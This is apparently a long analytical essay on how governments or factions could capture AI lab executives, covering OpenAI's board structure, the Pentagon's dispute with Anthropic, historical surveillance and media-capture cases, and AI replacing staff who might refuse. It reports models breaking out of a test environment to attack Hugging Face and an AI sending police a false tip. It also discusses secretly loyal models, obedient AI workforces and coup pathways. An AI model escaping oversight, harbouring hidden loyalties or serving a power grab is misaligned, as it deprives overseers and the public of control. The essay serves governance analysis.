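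According to Sutskever, the directors considered a proposal that weekend for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were enthusiastic, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the idea was dropped almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

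The idea of a merger had some basis in OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first. A merger might have been good for safety, but it would also have left one fewer lab making independent decisions, and the argument for having several labs depends on that independence. A few directors could have agreed to the merger over a weekend.

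Musk later filed a lawsuit that accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission and sought Altman's removal. Musk controlled a competing lab, so a victory would have let the head of one frontier developer help decide who ran another. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

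At the trial, Altman said OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He said that when they asked Musk, who wanted control of the company, what would happen to it when he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Sutskever said in his deposition that the person in charge of AGI will most likely be someone skilled at wielding power, and that choosing one will be like choosing between politicians.

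### The Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft's stake was slightly larger.

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), they give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The agreement does not describe the removal power as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors, but only the Foundation could choose the replacements.

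The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the restructuring because they supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. The California agreement requires the Foundation's written approval before the company can be sold, change its mission or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

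These terms allow California's attorney general, who is not a shareholder, to take disputes about the agreement to court. The notice period would also make it difficult to sell the company secretly. It would not have helped in November 2023, because the company does not have to give notice before dismissing a chief executive, and nor does a rival before hiring away the staff.

The critics who had campaigned against the restructuring considered the outcome much better than OpenAI's original proposal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) still calls the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission", but highlights the rules on safety decisions and the Foundation's power over directors as improvements.

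### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is weaker if those directors also sit on the Foundation's board. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, argued that this overlap significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire.

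Both states gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it appointed two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but put them on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, sees this as preparation for a stock market listing. Their companies are also OpenAI customers, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with its management, though it does not make them easy to capture.

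Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the OpenAI Foundation a second director who has no vote on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. He also joined the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he can question technical claims that a director without that background might have to take on trust. He also advises the federal government on AI standards, and in that role he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

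Two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board cannot control it. If the board has nine members, a majority is five, so they would need the votes of at least three directors who also sit on the company's board. They could still notice that something was wrong and tell the attorneys general, and they would have more independence to do so than any director would if the two boards were identical.

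Altman sits on both boards, and Taylor chairs both. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors also serving the company, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The training may help those who are honestly confused about their duties, but it is unlikely to stop a director who has already been won over.

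### Who can release a model, and who can stop it

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, Altman or someone he designates decides on releases, but the safety committee can require changes or halt a release. The committee reports to the Foundation's board, so Altman cannot simply overrule it.

The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not revised it to mention the two separate entities or the committee's power to require safeguards, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). If the framework conflicted with the California agreement, the agreement would presumably prevail in court. But employees deciding whether to obey an urgent order may be more likely to follow the company's own framework.

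The extent of the committee's authority is also unclear. California's agreement gives it an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters, including how the company develops and releases models. OpenAI has not published the contract that puts this right into practice or explained which decisions count as safety and security.

Someone who captured OpenAI's chief executive might not want to release anything. The chief executive could let a small group use an unreleased model inside the company, where customers and outside testers would never see it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models used internally. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules, largely covers models used by outsiders. Breaking the Frontier Governance Framework can lead to penalties under SB 53, so the framework with clearer legal consequences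 covers less of what a captured chief executive might do.

### How much of this anyone has tested

| Power | Who holds it | Reported use since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release a model | The chief executive or a designated alternative | Routine |
| Halt or delay a release | The Foundation's safety committee | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Yes, including two in July 2026 |
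| Remove the company's directors against their will | The Foundation's board | None |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | None |
| Approve a change of control | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | None |

The safety committee has the best record. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that management had not pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives, and that Altman has been willing to wait. It is little evidence that the committee could stop a chief executive who was determined to go ahead, because none of the delays appears to have led to a confrontation. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or for how long.

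In a 2026 accident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff had noticed suspicious activity on 27 June but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It has since said that its safety committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings.

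No one has suggested that a captor was involved. But if the company's own staff can miss hundreds of AI agents attacking another company, a committee of part-time directors could miss a few people misusing a model on a chief executive's orders. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so his answer may not reflect how he sees the committee's duties, but it doesn't suggest that the Foundation has built much capacity of its own.

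The board's attempt to remove Altman failed in 2023, and its power to do so has not been tested since. A board that dismissed him today would have some advantages over the 2023 board. Its members have more experience of running large organisations, and they know what happened last time. OpenAI also buys computing from several providers, so it depends less on one company that could hire its staff.

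The financial pressure would be much greater, however. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion in March 2026, and in June it filed confidentially for a stock market listing and arranged for employees to sell shares (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Employees who have already sold some shares may feel freer to support a board they agree with, but the others would have more to lose than in 2023. Once the company is listed, they could see the share price fall within minutes of the announcement.

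## How a government or faction could win over or compel a few executives

A government can get an executive to cooperate by offering something the executive wants, using the law, punishing refusal, or appealing to a shared conviction. A private faction has no police or regulators, so it has to rely mostly on offers and shared convictions unless it wins over officials first.

| Means | What it needs | How visible it is | Whom it reaches |
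| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inducement (contracts, permits, public office) | Something the executive wants and the captor can give | Contracts and appointments are usually public, but the promises behind them may not be | Usually one company, or several that compete for the same prize |
| Legal compulsion | A law that covers the demand, and courts that will enforce it | Public, unless the law imposes secrecy | Every company under that law |
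| Punishment | Something the executive fears losing, and officials with the discretion to take it | Often public, because a visible example deters others | One company directly, the rest through fear |
| Shared conviction | A belief or an emergency that executives already take seriously | Very hard to see, because nothing changes hands | Everyone who shares the belief |

Large companies rarely need the money that a government agency can pay them. In 2013 the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency paid AT&T more than $10 million a year to search its call records, under a voluntary contract with no court order. That was less than a hundredth of one percent of AT&T's revenue, so money was probably not its main reason for agreeing. The agency needed only one company, because AT&T's equipment also carried calls by other companies' customers, and those companies could not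 have fully protected their customers by refusing.

The head of an AI lab may care more about government approvals than money. Officials can speed up or hold back approval for a data centre, a power plant, a chip export licence or a merger without writing down what they expect in return.

### Telephone and internet companies after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 law normally required. The NSA needed the telephone companies' help because the traffic ran over their networks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a draft report on the programme by the agency's inspector general. According to the draft, which does not name the companies, two contacted the NSA soon after the 11 September attacks to ask how they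 could help, and three together gave it access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States.

Shared conviction seems to have been the main reason the companies cooperated. Almost everyone wanted to prevent another attack, and the officials who asked for help had the president's authority. They gave the companies letters instead of court orders. The Senate's intelligence committee later found that all but one of the letters said the attorney general considered the programme lawful. The exception came in 2004, when the Justice Department had declined to approve part of the programme. The White House counsel vouched for it instead, and the surveillance continued.

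In May 2006, USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had also given the NSA records of domestic calls, and that Qwest had refused. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either company had a contract with the NSA. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer that he had turned the agency down because it had no warrant and did not want to seek one.

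Customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies that helped, but Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008 and the courts dismissed the cases. Nacchio, who had refused, went to prison after a jury convicted him in 2007 of insider trading over shares he had sold in early 2001. He said that the NSA had first approached him in February 2001, before the attacks, and that the government had withheld contracts from Qwest because he refused, but he never proved this in court. Even if his prosecution had nothing to do with the refusal, an executive who knew about both might have hesitated to refuse.

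Qwest's refusal gave its customers some protection, at least for calls that stayed on its own network, but it did not protect anyone else. A refusal can put other companies on guard only if they hear about it, and Qwest did not warn the public because the request was secret. People learned of the warrantless surveillance only in December 2005, from the New York Times, which had held the story for about a year at the administration's request.

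Congress later let officials compel what they had previously requested. Laws passed in 2007 and 2008 allowed them to order internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Leaked slides about PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting this material, list nine companies, beginning with Microsoft in September 2007 and ending with Apple in October 2012. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers and said they supplied only what the law required.

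Yahoo refused at first and went to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. It lost, was threatened with fines of $250,000 a day if it didn't comply, and lost again on appeal in 2008. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that officials used the ruling to persuade other companies to comply, so Yahoo's challenge may have made it harder for those companies to refuse.

In principle, officials did not have to win over any chief executives for PRISM, because a company's lawyers will normally tell it to obey a valid order. Legal compulsion is therefore the easiest way to reach every company at once, but officials can demand only what the law covers. PRISM gave them data about foreign targets but no control over Microsoft or Apple.

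### Russian television and Chinese technology founders

Vladimir Putin's government took control of companies one at a time and in public. When Putin became president in May 2000, two businessmen had great influence over national television. Vladimir Gusinsky owned NTV, which criticised the war in Chechnya. Boris Berezovsky and his associates held 49% of ORT, the largest channel, and the state held the rest.

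Four days after Putin's inauguration, armed police raided Gusinsky's company. In June prosecutors jailed him for three days. In July he agreed to sell his media business to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, and the press minister signed an annex that promised to end the criminal case. Gusinsky then left Russia and said he had agreed under duress. Gazprom, which was already a large shareholder and creditor, took over NTV in April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used Gusinsky's detention to pressure him into selling.

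Berezovsky had not defended his rival Gusinsky. His channel, ORT, had helped Putin's side in the 1999 election campaign, while Gusinsky's NTV favoured Putin's opponents. In September 2000 Berezovsky published a letter saying that a senior official had told him to give up his ORT shares or end up like Gusinsky. He too went abroad, and sold the shares to Roman Abramovich, a businessman on good terms with the Kremlin.

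Many NTV journalists refused to work for Gazprom and moved to TV-6, a smaller channel that Berezovsky still controlled. A minority shareholder in TV-6 with links to the oil company Lukoil asked a court to liquidate the channel, and it went off the air in January 2002. Some of the journalists then moved to another channel, TVS, which the press ministry shut down in June 2003. The government needed only two owners to yield. The journalists' refusal delayed the result by about two years, and protests by thousands of people in Moscow did not prevent it.

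In China, punishing one founder made many others careful. Jack Ma, who co-founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled the payments company Ant, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later the authorities summoned him and halted Ant's share sale, worth about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion, and the same week they summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct their practices. Companies soon began publishing promises to comply.

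The founders of the retailer Pinduoduo and of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gave up their top posts in the following months. Neither blamed the government, and both may have had other reasons. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. No founder is known to have refused openly, so we don't know what would have happened to one who did. Some of the regulators' complaints were reasonable, since Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites, but a fine for a real abuse can also teach founders to obey.

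### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Their terms were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits caused no trouble at first, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

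In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

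On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the military to use and too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

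The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computers. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury dropped Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

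Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". By mid-April White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government could work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

### The Pentagon's reasons and the two rulings

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company's conduct in the negotiations made it untrustworthy. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested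 there had been a misunderstanding. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, a condition commanders would have good reason to object to.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supports the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

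People who worry about captured labs should take this argument seriously. If somebody had captured Anthropic's chief executive, the military would be right not to rely on a model whose next version he could alter. Removing Anthropic's limits would protect against a captured company, but it would hand the decision about surveillance and autonomous weapons to whoever controls the military, even if somebody had captured the government.

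The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, and a panel of appeals judges ruled against it two to one on 25 September.

| | District court in California, August | Appeals court in Washington, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A procurement law, section 3252, that originated in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
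| What counts as a supply chain risk | That an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon has deployed a model | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
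| Result | The designation, the order to agencies and the contractor ban were all unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems |

The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the courts disagree less about supply chain risk than the results suggest. They disagree mainly about the government's motive. Lin pointed out that nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that officials kept trying to make a deal with a company they described as hostile. Her explanation fits the contractor ban better, because the military can keep Claude out of its systems without making a company that supplies army boots stop using it in its own offices.

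Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the 2018 law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

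The courts' speed mattered almost as much as their conclusions, and a smaller lab might not have survived until the dispute was settled. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, a month after the president's order, so customers did not have to choose sides for long. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

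### What the other labs did

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the president's order. Altman had told staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's limits, and about 70 of them signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

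OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", the words Anthropic had rejected, but adds safeguards. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and its engineers stay involved. The contract prohibits using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, though OpenAI says the contract keeps today's standards in force. After a weekend of public criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance (GigaLaw, *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance*).

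In one respect OpenAI ended up with more power over the military's use of its model than Anthropic had, because it can monitor for violations and update its safety systems while the model is in use. The Pentagon accepted this but called Anthropic dangerous for a power Anthropic did not have. This suggests that officials objected less to a company having some control than to a company publicly refusing them.

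Google and Musk's xAI also reached agreements. On 1 May the Pentagon announced the full list of companies that would work on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He wanted several suppliers so that no one person could refuse on behalf of them all, which is much the same reason that others want several labs.

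Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, though the companies did not give up business to help their rival. Trade associations that represent many technology companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), and told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

### Resistance, warning or democratic control

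Anthropic's supporters can point out that its chief executive refused a demand from the US government and kept his job, the limits he had set and most of the company's customers. Nine months later, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A government or faction therefore cannot always win over or compel the head of a lab, at least where courts are independent and the lab is rich.

Other executives may still have concluded from the episode that refusing the Pentagon's demands is too risky, even if they don't think Anthropic was wrong. The Next Web reads the May agreements as a message that the Pentagon will replace any company that sets limits. Henderson similarly argued that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

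A third reading is that an elected government was checking unelected executives, as it should. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over Amodei. Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, and Anthropic had offered to leave quietly. This argument supports the decision to stop buying Claude, but it is a much weaker defence of the attempt to cut Anthropic off from other companies, a tactic the government could have used against any firm whose opinions it disliked.

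The Pentagon wanted different terms for its own use of Claude and did not try to run Anthropic, so this was not capture. But someone who did want to run a lab could threaten its leader in the same ways.

### Reserve officers and a consumer protection inquiry

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. The Army wanted them to spend about 120 hours a year advising it on technology. It has long commissioned doctors and lawyers in a similar way, and in 1942 it made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to speed up war production.

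No public evidence suggests that the commissions had an improper purpose, and none of the four executives could direct a lab. But the commissions give executives a second, honourable loyalty. In a dispute like Anthropic's, an executive who was also an officer might side with the Pentagon more readily, or might be the person best placed to tell generals they were making a mistake.

In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated several labs at once over whether their products endanger consumers, as CBS News describes in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).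 Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors.

The FTC had good reasons to ask, since OpenAI's models had attacked another company and Anthropic's AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide. An investigator who can demand documents is also one of the few outsiders who might discover that somebody has captured a lab.

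A captor who controlled the investigators could use the same power to drop the inquiry for executives who cooperated on some other matter and prolong it for those who did not. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary enforcement. Congress designed the commission to be independent of the president, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, so a president who wanted to steer such an inquiry would face fewer objections from within the commission.

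### One at a time or all at once

A captor who needs several labs can take them one after another, rather than all at once, by acting in secret so that nobody knows to respond. The captor can also do this in public if the other labs respond by giving in.

In a hypothetical example, a captor needs control of three labs, and each chief executive has a 50% chance of yielding. If they decide independently, the captor has a 12.5% chance of getting all three (0.5³). If the first capture discourages the others, so that each then has an 80% chance of yielding, the captor's chance rises to 32% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it alarms them and cuts their chance of yielding to 20% each, the captor's chance falls to 2% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2). The other executives' reaction changes the captor's chance sixteenfold, even though the first is equally likely to yield in both cases.

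Rivals mostly followed in the cases above. China's internet companies were promising to comply within six months of Ant's punishment, and the Pentagon announced its eight agreements nine weeks after it blacklisted Anthropic. But several of the eight companies had been selling to the military for years and never shared Anthropic's objections, so they might have signed the same terms without the dispute.

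In 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the Federal Bureau of Investigation unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook supported Apple in court. The government withdrew the case after it found another way into the phone.

Other companies had good reason to support Apple in 2016, because if it lost, any of them could face the same order next, and none could win business by complying in its place. The Pentagon's dispute, by contrast, left a contract open to any lab that agreed to its terms. Rival labs are therefore more likely to resist together when a demand threatens all of them and the first to give in gains nothing, so a government or faction that understands this will offer a reward for cooperation.

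Rivals also have to notice that a lab's executives have been captured. The telephone companies' cooperation stayed secret for four years, even though it involved many engineers and lawyers. A chief executive who comes to share a faction's aims leaves much less evidence, because there is no payment or order. But labs leak more than telephone companies did. Their staff talk to one another, change employers often and write open letters. OpenAI rewrote part of its Pentagon contract within three days of signing it because outsiders could read and criticise the terms. A capture therefore seems unlikely to stay secret for four years, but it could plausibly stay secret for a few months, which might be enough if AI is advancing quickly.

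How hard capture is also depends on how many labs a government or faction needs. The Pentagon needed a good enough model on acceptable terms, not Anthropic's in particular, so having several labs to choose from made it easier to find a willing one.

The American cases show that a government can get limited cooperation from most of an industry, quickly when it acts openly and for years when it acts in secret. They do not show that it could gain lasting control over several companies. Only the Russian government clearly did that, though the Chinese government came close with Ant. Both could jail or ruin an owner without much fear of the courts. An American president who wanted to direct three leading labs would have to get past judges like Lin as well as the chief executives. The September ruling makes that easier because it lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems without proving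 that the supplier had a bad motive.

A private faction would find it much harder than a government would to capture executives at one lab after another. It could not jail anyone or threaten to revoke a licence, and every executive it approached could go to the police. Having several labs therefore probably helps protect against a private faction, even if one person runs each lab. That protection would be weaker if the faction first won over a few senior officials, because it could then use the government's powers to pressure every lab.

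## What a compliant chief executive could make a lab do

A captured chief executive is useful to a captor only if the company carries out the executive's orders. The head of a lab needs only a handful of managers and engineers to sign a contract, cut off a customer or let a small group use an unreleased model. Training a new model takes many more people, including researchers, security teams and those who run the computers, and any of them could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

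Staff have stopped projects this way before. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage through Project Maven. About 4,000 signed a petition against it, around a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The same year, someone leaked Google's plans for a censored Chinese search engine to The Intercept, and Google later dropped them.

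Employees have less power when management thinks it can do without them. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Twitter kept running after Musk bought it in 2022, although by his account its staff fell from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months.

Staff may also go along with an order that is plainly illegal. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in official tests than they were on the road. Its engineers maintained the software for years. Outside researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Employees of a captured lab might not know they were doing anything wrong, because each would see only part of the work.

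Even so, the more people an order needs, the more likely it is that at least one will object. In an invented example, an order needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and telling an outsider. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI takes over the work of 45 of them, that chance rises to 77% (0.95⁵). Both figures would be higher if the chief executive could choose people who were unlikely to object.

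### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was well beyond the systems of April 2025. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and they describe three developments that would help these people do so.

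A compliant chief executive could make a lab build an AI workforce that is loyal to an institution's leaders. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people's reluctance has often limited what a ruler could do. AI systems that replace these people could be as obedient as their developers make them.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be completely obedient by default, because many people will want them to follow the law and ethical norms. But leaders have everyday reasons to prefer obedient systems. In one of its scenarios, a lab trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would hurt productivity. Even if nobody is planning a coup when the lab chooses these rules, the AI will then carry out harmful orders that break no law, which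 might include making the next model secretly loyal to someone.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The system's users believe it is working for them, so a captor doesn't need their agreement. Labs use their current models to help build the next ones, so a secret loyalty could pass to later models and eventually reach governments and armies that buy them.

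A 2025 paper argued that it would then be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. It would take a lot of technical work by people who might object, and the deception that researchers had managed to train into models was easy to discover. Automating AI research would remove many of those people from the process. Detection methods should improve too, and the paper leaves open whether concealment or detection will improve more. It warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the lab they are checking, or too little access to its models and training data.

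The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A faction planning a hacking or propaganda campaign would normally have to recruit specialists, any of whom might inform on it. A capable enough model could replace most of them. Executives could ask for unrestricted, unmonitored access by arguing that it would make them more productive, and they could assign more computing power to their own projects.

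Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because labs use their models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses two such models. One of them, Model 2, was slightly more capable overall in mid-July than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic offered to anyone outside the company. An advantage that small would not let anyone seize power, but automated research could widen it.

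Each of these developments makes the others easier, so a captor who achieved one would need less human help to achieve the rest. An obedient AI workforce could create a secret loyalty in a model, and a secretly loyal model could help its hidden master fully while doing less for everyone else.

Forethought's scenarios mostly leave out a problem that an outside captor would face. An AI workforce that obeys the chief executive doesn't automatically obey whoever is bribing or threatening the executive. By making the executive less dependent on staff, the AI workforce could also make the executive strong enough to turn on the captor. A captor who foresaw this might insist on controlling the models directly, which would involve more people and be harder to hide. The problem is smaller if the captor and the executive share a cause, and it doesn't arise if the executive is the one seeking power.

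### How far labs still depend on their staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development.

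A lab whose agents succeed at 46% of single tasks could not necessarily do without 46% of its researchers, because a project can depend on many tasks. If a project consists of ten such tasks and the agents' successes are independent, the chance that they complete all ten unaided is 0.46¹⁰, or about 0.04%. At 79% per task the chance is 9%, and at 95% it is 60%. This calculation underestimates agents that can notice a failure and try again, and overestimates agents if researchers mostly hand over tasks they expect them to manage. But it shows why a lab's dependence on staff could fall suddenly, with most of the drop coming as agents go from fairly reliable to very reliable.

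Google DeepMind's figures also show that the lab still needs its people. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but in October the company reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Across Google, AI generates 75% of new code and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how many people a chief executive could do without.

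The 88% doesn't measure how many different people do the steering, which matters more for capture. If one engineer can direct a hundred agents, a lab could have a human behind every change and still need only a few humans. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, while Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. This gap suggests that some researchers already direct far more AI labour than their colleagues, though it doesn't prove that any of them is doing the work of ten people.

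Experts disagree about where the automation of AI research will lead. Newman, Khan and colleagues describe the disagreement in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated, leaving humans less able to understand and control AI. Others see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

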